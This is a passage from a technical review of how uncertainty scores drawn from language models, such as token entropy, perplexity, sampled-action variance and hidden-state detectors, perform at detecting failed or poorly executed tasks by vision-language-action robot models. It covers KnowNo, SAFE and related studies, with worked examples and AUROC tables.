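A more faithful definition would call two actions equivalent if they lead to the same outcome. This is hard to use during a rollout, because the robot can carry out only one of them. The outcome also depends on what the robot does afterwards, so a slightly poor grasp may be harmless if the next chunk corrects it. A simulator could try each candidate, but only if it reproduced contact and friction accurately. In practice, researchers have to use cruder methods, such as grouping sampled actions by similarity, which *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*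 (2026) includes in its tests of failure detectors.

### KnowNo: choosing among written plans

Token probabilities can work well on a robot when each token has a clear meaning. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system in which a language model plans in words and a separate controller moves the robot.

Ren and colleagues addressed a difficulty that also affects FAST. The probability of a written plan is the product of its token probabilities, so it depends heavily on the plan's length, and they found that it measures confidence poorly. They avoided this problem by turning planning into a multiple-choice question. The language model first writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses a letter. Its decision is a single token with five possible values, each of which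 stands for an option that a person can read and judge.

Conformal prediction turns these five probabilities into a rule for asking for help. The researchers collected 400 example situations and marked the correct option in each. For every example $i$, they computed the score $\kappa_i = 1 - \hat f(x_i)_{y_i}$, where $\hat f(x_i)_{y_i}$ is the probability the model gave the correct option. In the simplest version, with an accepted error rate of 15%, the threshold $\hat q$ is the 341st of the 400 scores in ascending order. In a new situation, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least $1 - \hat q$. If only one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

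Suppose $\hat q$ is 0.8, so options with a probability of 0.2 or more are kept. The instruction is to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model gives 0.5 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, both are kept and the robot asks which one the user means. If the model gives 0.9 to the plastic bowl, only that option is kept and the robot goes ahead.

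The correct option will be in the set at least 85% of the time if new situations come from the same source as the examples. This guarantee holds even if the language model's probabilities are inaccurate, but worse probabilities lead to larger sets and more questions. GPT-3.5, for example, was biased towards options D and E. With a target of 85%, its plans were still right 87% of the time, but the system asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2.

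Ren and colleagues also extended the guarantee to situations with several acceptable options, such as bringing either of two soft drinks, and to plans with several steps. They score a sequence of steps by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct choice at any step, so a single doubtful decision isn't averaged out.

A VLA lacks the conditions that make this work. It has no short list of options and usually no single correct token, since neighbouring bins or other spellings may serve equally well. Labelling the right letter in 400 kitchen situations takes a few hours, but labelling the right bin for every degree of freedom at every timestep would take far longer, even where a right bin exists. Karli and colleagues add that KnowNo does not carry over directly because errors in a VLA often build up gradually, through drift or misalignment, rather than coming from one bad choice. *Temporal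 Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) likewise argues that calibrating individual actions is not enough to predict whether a rollout will succeed.

KnowNo's guarantee also covers only the choice of plan, whereas a VLA has to produce the movements that carry it out. The guarantee assumes that the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly, that the person answers truthfully and that the controller can carry out the chosen plan. In the kitchen experiment with a real mobile robot, KnowNo reached the right plan in 87% of trials, against a target of 85%, but the robot completed the task in only 76%. In roughly one trial in nine, the robot failed even though the plan was right. The probabilities over the five letters contain no information about how accurately the arm will move. On a simpler tabletop task, KnowNo reached the right plan in 76% of trials and the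 robot completed the task in 74%.

KnowNo shows that token probabilities can support a precise guarantee when designers make each token a meaningful choice that someone can mark as right or wrong. Action-token scores may still be useful, though. KnowNo also differs from a VLA in its model, training and labels, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of the tokens. An uncertainty score can also rank rollouts well without a clear physical interpretation. If a difficult scene flattens the model's probabilities across most tokens, average entropy will rise before failures, whatever each token means. Only experiments with failed and successful rollouts can establish whether this happens often enough to be useful.

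## Do camera input and model complexity make uncertainty harder to measure?

Karli and colleagues say researchers had not yet adapted language-model uncertainty scores to VLAs for two reasons. The mapping from tokens to actions is complex, and the inputs have more dimensions, since a VLA receives camera images as well as text.

The explanation is one sentence that cites two surveys and no experiment. *Toward General-Purpose Robots via Foundation Models* (Hu et al., 2023) plots robot systems by the complexity of their inputs and outputs, and counts images as more complex than text. It also says that individual robot actions usually lack the meaning and compositional structure that language models use. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Firoozi et al., 2023) calls slow inference a bottleneck for robots that have to react in real time. These are reasonable points about robot control, but none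 is a measurement of how entropy or perplexity behaves when a model takes camera input. Both surveys also first appeared before OpenVLA and π0-FAST.

Karli and colleagues argue for their claim about actions at more length, by contrasting VLAs with planners like KnowNo. That argument doesn't involve cameras, and they give no argument for their claim about inputs.

Uncertainty is indeed hard to measure. A newer review, also called *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), still lists reliable uncertainty estimates as an open problem.

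### More pixels do not change the entropy formula

Entropy is calculated from the model's output probabilities, so the formula does not include the size of the input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and doubling its width and height quadruples that. At either size, probability spread evenly over OpenVLA's 256 bins has an entropy of 5.545 nats.

There is also evidence that token probabilities stay informative in models that take camera input. *Trust Your Instincts* (Chen, Yuan et al., 2026) reports that VLAs with discrete action tokens are significantly more likely to succeed on rollouts where they generate actions with higher confidence.

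The number of dimensions does matter for scores that estimate the entropy of the network's internal vectors (its embeddings) from samples. Dividing each dimension into 10 intervals gives 1,000 cells in three dimensions but $10^{20}$ in twenty, which is more than any realistic number of rollouts could fill. *Tri-Info* (2026), a method for predicting VLA failures, therefore trains a second network to compress the embeddings before estimating their entropy. Token entropy avoids this problem because the model outputs the whole distribution.

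A better argument about inputs is that a robot's demonstrations include only a small part of the possible combinations of lighting, camera position, clutter and object appearance. A deployed VLA will therefore often receive images unlike those it trained on. The entropy formula still gives a value for such images, but that value may be a poor indicator of whether the model has interpreted the scene correctly.

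### A model can misread a scene and still be confident

Suppose a shadow makes it unclear whether a mug stands on the left or the right. With $o$ for the image and $s$ for the true arrangement, the ideal distribution over actions $a$ averages over the possible arrangements:

$$p(a \mid o) = \sum_s p(s \mid o)\,p(a \mid s).$$

If the mug is on the left with probability 0.6 and each arrangement requires a different specific action, the entropy over actions is 0.673 nats. A model that classifies the mug as on the left early in its visual processing, and computes its action from that alone, would have an entropy near 0. Training pushes the model towards the average over both arrangements for the kinds of images in its data, but doesn't directly constrain its response to unfamiliar images.

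Robot training data can encourage such premature readings. *LangForce* (2026) compares an ordinary VLA with a version that receives images but no instruction:

| LIBERO suite | Success with instruction | Success without instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO-10 | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three suites, each scene has only one task, so the image alone is nearly enough to determine what to do. LIBERO-Goal uses the same scene for ten tasks, and the 9.8% success rate is about what guessing would produce. A VLA trained mostly on scenes with one task each could learn to choose its movements from the scene alone. It might then confidently carry out the old task when given a new instruction in a familiar scene. This is a plausible cause of confident errors, but the experiment measured success rates, not token probabilities.

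*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) comes closer to a direct test because it changes only the image in the simulator. Mahato and Ren tested an OpenVLA model, fine-tuned on LIBERO-10, on five tasks, with 20 rollouts per task in each condition. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced successes from 57 to 17 out of 100 rollouts.

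They then tested whether any signal could distinguish the last 15 steps before a failure from much earlier steps in the same failed rollouts. For one candidate, action disagreement, they jittered the image slightly, sampled the resulting actions and measured how much they varied. Its AUROC was 0.496, which is no better than guessing. A logistic regression on the activations of one internal layer reached 0.972.

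The robot's actions did not become less stable as failure approached, even though the network's activations contained information about the coming failure. This is consistent with a confident misreading but does not establish one, because Mahato and Ren did not record token probabilities. The rectangle was also present from the first step, so disagreement may have been high throughout the rollout, which a comparison of early and late steps would miss.

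The 0.972 AUROC warrants even more caution. The regression was fitted and tested on rollouts with the same tasks, starting states and random seed, so it may partly have learned how far a task had progressed. When Mahato and Ren shifted the image instead of covering it, the AUROC fell to 0.689. Even with its alarm threshold set on unaltered images, the same detector started 3.32 warnings per rollout on unaltered images. A third change, to the colours, produced no failures in 100 rollouts, which is hard to reconcile with the 43 failures on unaltered images.

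Karli and colleagues recorded token entropy with moved and unfamiliar objects, and found that thresholds on it gave near-chance accuracy and many false alarms. The false alarms don't show that the unfamiliar objects raised the entropy, because the thresholds were set to miss at most 20% of the cases that needed help. If a score poorly separates the cases that need help from those that don't, such a threshold has to be low enough to flag almost everything.

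### Reading uncertainty from visual processing

If a model's output can fail to show that it misread an image, it makes sense to look for signs of uncertainty earlier in the network. Most research on this approach uses vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images.

*Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) computes an entropy for the image itself. The model represents an image as a series of vectors, one for each visual token. The method takes the final-layer vector $h_j$ of each of the $M$ visual tokens and passes it through the part of the network that normally turns vectors into word probabilities. It then averages the entropies:

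$$H_{\mathrm{vis}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} H\bigl(\mathrm{softmax}(W h_j)\bigr),$$

where $W$ is the output layer. Disturbing the images consistently raised this value, in most cases by a statistically significant amount. The paper uses it to find ambiguous images on which semantic entropy is nevertheless low, meaning that the model keeps giving the same answer to a picture it has not clearly resolved. A high $H_{\mathrm{vis}}$ could expose some of those cases. But the model's training doesn't require visual tokens to correspond to words, so the absolute value has no obvious meaning.

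In *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026) measure uncertainty with the entropy of the output tokens, but give more weight to tokens that depend on the image. They first compared vision-language models' internal vectors with and without the image, and found that correct, confident answers relied on the image more than wrong, uncertain ones did.

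Their score, VIG-TUQ, measures this dependence in two ways. It compares the probabilities for each token with those the model gives when the image is missing, and it adds up the attention that the model pays to the image while it produces the token. Each measurement is divided by its total over the answer, which gives token $t$ a share $d_t$ of the first and a share $g_t$ of the second. The score is

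$$U = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\alpha_d\,d_t + \alpha_g\,g_t\bigr)H_t,$$

where $H_t$ is the token's entropy and the two $\alpha$ values are adjustable weights.

Suppose an answer has three tokens with entropies of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0. The mean entropy is 0.4. Now suppose the third token has 80% of both shares and the other two have 10% each. With both weights set to 0.5, the score is 0.82. The uncertain token counts for more because it depends on the picture.

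Hoche and colleagues tested the score on seven models and four sets of questions about images, with a language model judging the answers.

| Score | OKVQA | VizWiz | VQA-RAD | AdVQA | Seconds per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token entropy | 0.627 | 0.650 | 0.642 | 0.612 | 1.01 |
| VIG-TUQ, image removal only | 0.628 | 0.664 | 0.638 | 0.605 | 1.32 |
| VIG-TUQ, attention only | 0.648 | 0.676 | 0.670 | 0.629 | 1.21 |
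| VIG-TUQ, both | 0.653 | 0.679 | 0.684 | 0.631 | 1.37 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.664 | 0.649 | 0.652 | 0.632 | 4.69 |

*The first four columns of numbers give the AUROC, averaged over the seven models. The time includes producing the answer.*

The gains over token entropy are between 0.019 and 0.042, and most of them come from the attention part. The researchers tuned the settings for each combination of model and question set. The advantage mostly remains with one setting per model, although for Qwen3.5-2B it is only 0.011, less than the standard deviation of 0.015. Plain token entropy does better than chance on all four sets but worse than perplexity did on most of the short text questions. The models and questions differ, so this does not prove that images caused the drop.

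VIG-TUQ cannot solve the problem of confident misreading, because it still multiplies its weights by token entropy. Hoche and colleagues mention a model that is shown a blue orange and confidently gives its colour as orange. If every token in that answer has an entropy of 0.01 and the two weights add up to 1, the score is 0.01 however much the image contributed. The shares are also relative, so a model that barely uses the image for any token can have the same shares as one that relies on it heavily for all of them.

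Attention by itself is not a dependable sign of correctness either. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* examined how tightly three vision-language models focused their attention on particular parts of an image. Over more than 50,000 samples, this focus had almost no correlation with correctness (about 0.001), while agreement between repeated answers had a correlation of 0.429. The result doesn't contradict the table above, because VIG-TUQ uses the amount of attention rather than how tightly it is focused, and only to decide which entropies to count. But it makes it unlikely that an operator could tell from a robot's attention map alone whether the robot has understood the scene.

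Hoche and colleagues did not test VIG-TUQ on robots, where the benefit might be smaller. Some words in a written answer depend on the picture and others follow from grammar, whereas nearly every action token depends on where objects are, so the weights may vary less.

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) argue in *SCALE* that changing how a VLA selects its actions is not enough when the scene is ambiguous, because the model's view of the scene stays fixed. Their method uses the model's uncertainty to adjust both its visual processing and its choice of action. But the method measures that uncertainty from the action tokens, so it would adjust the visual processing very little if the model misread the scene but was confident in its action.

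### The cost of asking a large model more than once

Token entropy takes little extra compute, even in a large network. OpenVLA's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so computing the entropy from the token probabilities takes on the order of a hundred thousand operations. Producing those probabilities takes roughly 14 billion, about two for each of the model's 7 billion parameters.

Model size makes uncertainty scores harder to compute when they need several models or several runs. An ensemble of five OpenVLA models would require extra training and take 70 GB of memory instead of 14 GB, at two bytes per parameter. If all five started from the same pretrained network, they might share its visual errors and predict the same wrong action, so their disagreement could be low even when the action is wrong.

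Robots also have little time to measure uncertainty. A robot that carries out a chunk of 10 actions at 20 actions per second needs a new chunk every half second. If one prediction takes 0.15 seconds, five in a row take 0.75 seconds and the arm has to wait. Running them in parallel avoids the wait but needs more hardware. Firoozi and colleagues add that many large models run in remote data centres, so the delay also depends on a network that the robot cannot control. Choi and colleagues consider methods that need several forward passes impractical for deployment.

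These computing demands have led researchers to look for scores that need only one trained model. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) questions whether ensembles are necessary, and adds small modules that use a trained VLA's embeddings to estimate how well its training data cover the current situation. For models that use flow matching, *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) derives a score from the velocity field and reports a shorter delay than an entropy-based alternative. Hardware limits therefore restrict the choice of method but don't make uncertainty impossible to measure.

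### When one module is certain and another is not

Model structure is a more basic obstacle to measuring uncertainty than model size. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tests models including π0.5, which couples a vision-language backbone to a separate "action expert", and CogACT, which passes the backbone's output to a diffusion module (a network that turns noise into movements). In such models, the part that interprets the scene and the part that generates the movement can be uncertain about different things.

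Suppose the backbone chooses a discrete code $z$, such as "grasp the mug", and the action module then chooses a movement $a$ from a finite list. The total entropy is

$$H(z,a \mid o) = H(z \mid o) + H(a \mid z,o).$$

If the backbone assigns probability 0.95 to one code and 0.05 to another, the first term is 0.199. If the action module is equally likely to approach from the left or the right, whichever code it receives, the second term is 0.693. A score that uses only the backbone's probabilities would leave out more than three quarters of the total.

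The backbone's entropy can also overstate uncertainty about the movement. If the backbone is evenly split between two codes that lead to the same movement, its entropy is 0.693 even though the arm's movement is certain. Adding the two terms would not fix this, because the sum still includes uncertainty about which code is chosen.

*Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) adapts four token scores from language models to several kinds of robot model. For its diffusion-based models, it takes the token probabilities from a discrete representation that comes before the diffusion stage. The scores therefore leave out any variation that the diffusion stage adds to the movement, so a low score shows low uncertainty only in the earlier part of the model.

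## Can language-model metrics detect failed or poorly executed robot tasks?

*SAFE* provides the most direct test. It mainly presents a trained failure detector, but it also computes four token scores and thirteen other baselines on the same rollouts. The token scores detect failures poorly. They perform close to chance for OpenVLA and on a real robot arm, and a little better for π0-FAST.

### How SAFE tested the scores

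The researchers ran OpenVLA, π0-FAST and π0 on LIBERO-10, with 50 rollouts of each of the ten tasks. OpenVLA completed 53.7% of its rollouts, π0-FAST 60.2% and π0 85.2%. They also tested an independent reproduction of π0 in a second simulator, SimplerEnv, and used π0-FAST to control a real Franka arm.

Each LIBERO experiment used seven tasks to train detectors and choose settings, with three random tasks held out as "unseen", and was repeated with new splits. The split matters little for the token scores because they need no training. For them, the seen tasks were used only to choose between the score of each step alone and the running total since the start of the rollout. Any difference between a token score's results on seen and unseen tasks therefore mostly reflects which tasks landed in which group.

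At each step, the model outputs $m$ tokens. With $p_i$ for the probability of the selected token and $H_i$ for the entropy at position $i$, the four scores are

$$\max_i(-\ln p_i),\qquad -\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \ln p_i,\qquad \max_i H_i,\qquad \frac{1}{m}\sum_i H_i.$$

The average negative log-probability is the logarithm of the perplexity.

A rollout has many steps but only one label, so the researchers gave each rollout the highest score it reached at any step. This matches an alarm that goes off the first time a score passes a threshold. If a rollout's scores are 0.2, 0.3, 1.4 and 0.2, a threshold of 1 sets off the alarm at the third step, and the low score at the fourth step doesn't cancel it.

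| Signal | Learns from failed rollouts | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | π0, LIBERO-10 | π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv | π0-FAST, real arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest negative log-probability | No | 0.538 | 0.694 | – | – | 0.486 |
| Average negative log-probability | No | 0.516 | 0.580 | – | – | 0.473 |
| Highest entropy | No | 0.531 | 0.630 | – | – | 0.535 |
| Average entropy | No | 0.500 | 0.586 | – | – | 0.461 |
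| Variance of ten sampled actions | No | 0.654 | 0.745 | 0.752 | 0.679 | – |
| Cluster entropy of ten sampled actions | No | 0.514 | 0.805 | 0.721 | 0.737 | – |
| Disagreement between successive chunks | No | – | 0.812 | 0.694 | 0.704 | 0.380 |
| Cosine distance between hidden states | Yes | 0.695 | 0.846 | 0.703 | 0.713 | 0.595 |
| SAFE-LSTM | Yes | 0.725 | 0.845 | 0.711 | 0.801 | 0.587 |
| SAFE-MLP | Yes | 0.735 | 0.804 | 0.733 | 0.848 | 0.642 |

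*AUROC on unseen tasks, averaged over three random splits in simulation and five on the real arm. A dash means that the signal does not apply or that the researchers did not test it.*

### Token scores barely separate failures from successes

Average entropy has an AUROC of 0.500 for OpenVLA, the same as guessing, and 0.586 for π0-FAST. The best token result is 0.694, for the least probable selected token in π0-FAST. That is within the range of 0.65 to 0.89 that Cao and colleagues found for perplexity on factual questions.

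The 0.694 is not very reliable, though, because its standard deviation over the three splits is 0.136 and it comes from the best of four scores, chosen after the results were known. The same score reaches only 0.613 on the seen tasks. For OpenVLA, both averages fall to about 0.45 on the seen tasks, so failed rollouts tended to have slightly lower scores than successful ones.

The two models also fail differently, which may explain part of the gap between them. When π0-FAST fails on LIBERO, its actions typically become unstable and the arm moves into odd positions, sometimes out of the camera's view. In most of OpenVLA's failures, the arm freezes or shakes around one position in the middle of the task. When the arm freezes, the model gets nearly the same image at every step and may well output the same tokens with high probability each time. This explanation is a guess, since *SAFE* doesn't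 break the token scores down by type of failure.

Stuck robots account for enough failures that this matters. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) sorts failures by type on a variant of LIBERO-10. The robot was stuck or made no progress in 24.5% of π0.5's failures and 30.2% of failures by GR00T, a robot model from NVIDIA. On a real robot, the share for GR00T was 12.2%.

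### Sampling several actions works better

*SAFE* borrows repeated sampling from semantic entropy, drawing ten actions at every step. The simplest measure of disagreement among these actions is total variance, the sum of the variances of the action's dimensions. It also applies to π0 because it can be computed without the actions' probabilities.

Total variance reaches 0.654 for OpenVLA and 0.745 for π0-FAST, outperforming every token score on both models. Most of this signal seems to come from the gripper. The variance of the gripper command alone reaches 0.645 for OpenVLA, 0.744 for π0-FAST and 0.752 for π0, almost the same as the total in each case. The gripper probably dominates the sum because its command can jump between open and closed, whereas a position command usually changes by a small amount.

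The total variance can hide useful information. The variance of the position commands alone has an AUROC of 0.800 for π0-FAST, better than the total variance, but only 0.547 for π0. The best part of the action to monitor differs between models.

Cluster entropy is closer to the original semantic entropy. An algorithm starts with each of the ten sampled actions as its own group and repeatedly merges similar groups until the remaining ones are further apart than a threshold $\delta$. The score is the entropy of the group sizes. If eight actions end up in one group and two in another, it is

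$$-(0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2) = 0.50.$$

The results vary a lot between models. Cluster entropy reaches 0.805 for π0-FAST but only 0.514 for OpenVLA. The best threshold for deciding when two actions "mean the same" also varied by a factor of 100, from 0.01 for OpenVLA to 0.2 for π0-FAST and 1 for the π0 reproduction in SimplerEnv. The researchers needed labelled rollouts to choose it.

Another method, STAC, measures how much successive action chunks differ where they overlap in time. If the model predicts movements for the next second and then predicts again half a second later, both chunks contain a plan for the same half second. The full version compares many samples from each step. With ten samples, it has the highest AUROC of any method for π0-FAST on unseen tasks (0.853), but it falls to 0.479 for π0. The version in the table compares a single chunk with the next one, so it needs no extra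 sampling, and it beats every token score for π0-FAST in simulation. OpenVLA predicts one action at a time, so it has no overlapping chunks to compare.

### What sampling costs

Sampling ten actions takes less than ten times as long as sampling one because a graphics card can compute them in parallel. On an RTX 3090, it made π0 1.52 times slower and π0-FAST 2.21 times slower. *SAFE* considers this slowdown too large for controlling a real robot and leaves the sampling methods out of its experiment on a real robot arm.

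That seems a little strict. The robot in the earlier example has half a second to make a prediction that normally takes 0.15 seconds. Slowing the prediction by a factor of 2.21 raises the time to 0.33 seconds, which still fits. A robot with faster control, a larger model or a weaker processor might not have enough time. The trained SAFE detectors add less than a millisecond.

### Hidden states, and what labelled failures add

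A VLA's hidden states are the vectors it computes before it produces an action. *SAFE* takes them from the last layer, just before the model turns them into token probabilities or, in π0, into a velocity field. *SAFE* plotted these vectors for π0-FAST on LIBERO-10 and found that those from failed rollouts of different tasks moved into the same region. In one example, the vectors entered that region when the robot dropped a pot.

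The simplest hidden-state detectors store vectors from successful and failed training rollouts. With $e_t$ for the current vector, their score is

$$s_t = d(e_t, E_{\text{succ}}) - d(e_t, E_{\text{fail}}),$$

where $d$ is a distance to each stored set. If the current vector is at distance 3 from the successes and 1 from the failures, the score is 2. The best of these distances on average uses the angle between vectors and takes the mean over the nearest stored examples.

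The SAFE detectors replace the distance with a small network trained on the same labelled rollouts. SAFE-MLP processes each step separately and adds up its outputs over time. SAFE-LSTM uses a network with memory and outputs a number between 0 and 1 at each step. Averaged over the four simulated benchmarks, the AUROC on unseen tasks is 0.780 for SAFE-MLP, 0.770 for SAFE-LSTM and 0.739 for cosine distance.

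For the two models that output tokens, most of the benefit comes from using the hidden states rather than from adding a network. Averaged over OpenVLA and π0-FAST in simulation, cosine distance and SAFE-MLP both have an AUROC of 0.770, compared with 0.616 for the highest negative log-probability. The last layer's vectors determine the token probabilities, so the information about failure was present just before the model produced its distribution, but the token scores did not capture it.

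These detectors have an advantage over token scores because they learn from examples of failure. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that failed rollouts can be expensive and unsafe to collect, and may not include the failures a robot meets in new conditions. It is fairer to compare token scores with other signals that don't learn from failures, but even the best token score detects failures less well than the variance of sampled actions for both OpenVLA and π0-FAST in simulation.

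Hidden states can also help detect failures without failure labels. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) measures how far each token's last-layer vector lies from those in the training data, and combines this distance with a check on whether successive actions agree. The paper reports that the combination often outperforms methods that require much more computation.

Distance from the training data, however, measures unfamiliarity rather than failure. *SAFE* argues that treating every unfamiliar situation as a failure is too restrictive for a VLA, because VLAs sometimes succeed at tasks they were not trained on. An alarm that correctly detects unfamiliar scenes could therefore still interrupt many successful rollouts.

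### Do failed rollouts just run longer?

LIBERO stops a rollout as soon as the robot completes the task, but lets a failed rollout run to the time limit. A detector that only counts steps would therefore separate failures from successes perfectly once the rollouts had finished.

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) shows how strong this effect is. On LIBERO-Spatial, successful rollouts took a median of 13 prediction steps and failed ones took 28. The number of steps alone distinguished failures from successes with an AUROC of 1.000.

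Taking the maximum of a score over the rollout can turn this difference in length into apparent skill. Suppose a score is pure noise, drawn in the same way at every step, and compare a failed rollout of 28 steps with a successful one of 13. The highest of the 41 values is equally likely to occur at any step, so it falls in the failed rollout with probability

$$\frac{28}{28+13} = 0.683.$$

A useless score would thus have an AUROC of 0.68. Adding up the scores is even worse because, if every step contributes a positive amount, the longer rollout will nearly always have the larger total.

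*SAFE* controls for this problem by cutting all rollouts of each LIBERO task to the length of the shortest one before computing the AUROC. In SimplerEnv and on the real arm, every rollout of a task runs for the same time whether or not the robot succeeds. The 0.694 for π0-FAST therefore can't be explained by failed rollouts running longer.

However, the control changes what the LIBERO figures measure. If the fastest success takes 200 steps and the limit is 500, a token score that rises only when the robot drops a mug at step 300 rises too late to affect the AUROC. The AUROC therefore measures how well a score predicts failure from the early part of a rollout.

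Some early predictions may reflect the difficulty of a task more than any mistake by the robot. For π0-FAST on LIBERO, SAFE-MLP flagged about 40% of failures after the first timestep, when the arm had barely moved. At that point, the detector could have had little information beyond the starting scene and the instruction.

Later studies need the same scrutiny. *Foresight* (2026), for example, also uses the maximum score in each rollout as the rollout's overall score. Results can depend on how long a rollout continues after the failure, as well as on its total length. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) found that 64–66% of the frames in OpenVLA's failed LIBERO rollouts came after the failure had begun. A detector can do well on such data by recognizing that a robot has already failed, which is easier and much less useful than warning of a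 failure in advance.

### Results on a real arm

For its real-arm experiment, *SAFE* collected 30 successful and 30 failed rollouts of π0-FAST on each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, unfolding a cloth and putting a marker in a cup. It did not fine-tune the model on these tasks. On the three unseen tasks in each split, the four token scores ranged from 0.461 to 0.535. Even on the seen tasks, the best of the four reached only 0.592.

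The other methods also performed poorly. SAFE-MLP's AUROC fell from 0.868 on seen tasks to 0.642 on unseen ones, and that of the best distance measure fell from about 0.80 to 0.60. *SAFE* suggests that the failures on these more varied tasks had less in common. Disagreement between successive chunks, which did so well for π0-FAST in simulation, had an AUROC of 0.380, meaning that successes tended to show more disagreement than failures. Robots that freeze when they fail could produce that pattern, and one of the failures pictured in *SAFE* is a frozen arm.

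*Sparse Internal Features*, the study of OpenVLA's failed frames, also found that its monitors did much worse on a physical robot than in simulation, with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.60 on two real tasks. To test whether a shortage of data caused the drop, the researchers cut the LIBERO data down to the same number of rollouts, and the monitors still reached a median AUROC of 0.86 to 1.00. They attribute the drop to how much of each failure the recordings contain. That explanation may apply less to *SAFE*, whose real rollouts of a task all ran to the same length even if the robot failed early.

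Alarm thresholds also transferred imperfectly to unseen tasks. *SAFE* used conformal prediction to set thresholds on successful rollouts of seen tasks, then applied them to unseen tasks, where conformal prediction doesn't guarantee the false-alarm rate. On three of the five benchmarks, its detectors exceeded the chosen false-alarm rate, and none of the baselines consistently stayed within it.

### Scoring how well a robot did the job

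A robot can complete a task badly, for example by putting an apple in a basket only after dropping it twice and knocking over nearby objects. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Visual Language Action-enabled Robots*, Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked whether uncertainty scores track such differences in quality among successful rollouts.

The experiments tested OpenVLA, π0 and SpatialVLA (a VLA designed around three-dimensional positions) in SimplerEnv. The four tasks were picking up an object, moving it near another, putting it in a container and putting it on top of another object. Each model attempted every task in 500 random scenes. Of the 6,000 rollouts, 908 succeeded.

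Two engineers watched the successful rollouts and labelled them high, medium or low quality, and a third settled disagreements. For picking up an object, "high" meant a direct approach with no hesitation or drops, and "low" meant long delays, several drops or repeated failed attempts. The labels showed differences in quality that success rates don't measure. SpatialVLA picked up the object 191 times and π0 161 times, and the engineers rated 132 of SpatialVLA's successes as high quality but only 51 of π0's.

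The study computes four scores from token probabilities. For each token, they are:

- 1 minus the highest probability;
- 1 minus the gap between the two highest probabilities;
- DeepGini, which is $1-\sum_i p_i^2$;
- entropy.

π0's probabilities come from its language-model part, which does not itself output the movements. Each score is an average over tokens and then over the whole rollout, so a brief spike has little effect.

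Highest token probability and entropy can rank the uncertainty of two distributions differently. Suppose one distribution assigns 0.6 to one token and 0.4 to another, while a second assigns 0.7 to one token and 0.05 to each of six others. The first is more uncertain when measured by one minus the highest probability (0.4 against 0.3), but less uncertain when measured by entropy (0.67 against 1.15 nats), because its remaining probability is all on one token instead of spread over six.

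Three more scores use only the robot's actions and measure how abruptly they change. Position instability is the average absolute difference between one action and the next. Velocity instability applies the same idea to changes in those differences:

$$u_t = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\bigl|a_{t,d}-2a_{t-1,d}+a_{t-2,d}\bigr|,$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions in an action. Acceleration instability goes one step further. If the commands for one dimension are 0, 1, 2, 3, the position instability is 1 but the other two are 0, since the change is steady. If the commands are 0, 1, 0, 1, the position instability is still 1, but velocity instability is 2 and acceleration instability is 4. So these two scores pick out an arm that jerks back and forth.

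The last action-based score, execution variability, runs the model four times on the same input and takes the standard deviation of the resulting actions. It mostly failed. In six of the twelve combinations of model and task, all the repeated runs gave identical actions, so the score was zero. *SAFE*'s variance score avoids this by deliberately sampling different actions. Execution variability was also slow because Valle and colleagues ran separate copies of the model. It added 1.06 seconds per prediction for OpenVLA and 2.94 seconds for SpatialVLA, roughly three to four times the normal prediction time.

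Token scores took much less time to compute, but they still added 3.5% to OpenVLA's prediction time, 14% to π0's and 20% to SpatialVLA's, according to the revised version of *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*.

### Quality and failure give different answers

The revised study uses Spearman's rank correlation to measure how uncertainty relates to rollout quality. The correlation is 1 if the uncertainty scores put the rollouts in the same order as the engineers did, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. A positive value means that worse rollouts tended to have higher uncertainty.

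It also reports how often a success in each quality group scores higher than a failed rollout. Subtracting that figure from 1 gives the group's AUROC, and averaging the group AUROCs, weighted by group size, gives an AUROC for all successes. The table shows the group and overall AUROCs for token entropy and for velocity instability, one of the two action scores the study recommends.

| Task | Model | Successes | Entropy: correlation with poor quality | Entropy: AUROC for failure | Velocity instability: correlation with poor quality | Velocity instability: AUROC for failure |
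| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up | OpenVLA | 32 | 0.443 | 0.42 | 0.412 | 0.51 |
| Pick up | π0 | 161 | 0.173 | 0.62 | 0.833 | 0.56 |
| Pick up | SpatialVLA | 191 | 0.597 | 0.81 | 0.608 | 0.73 |
| Move near | OpenVLA | 69 | −0.079 | 0.40 | 0.181 | 0.28 |
| Move near | π0 | 60 | 0.360 | 0.69 | 0.131 | 0.58 |
| Move near | SpatialVLA | 104 | 0.482 | 0.54 | 0.285 | 0.40 |
| Put in | π0 | 72 | −0.084 | 0.42 | 0.077 | 0.52 |
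| Put in | SpatialVLA | 42 | 0.547 | 0.57 | 0.348 | 0.42 |
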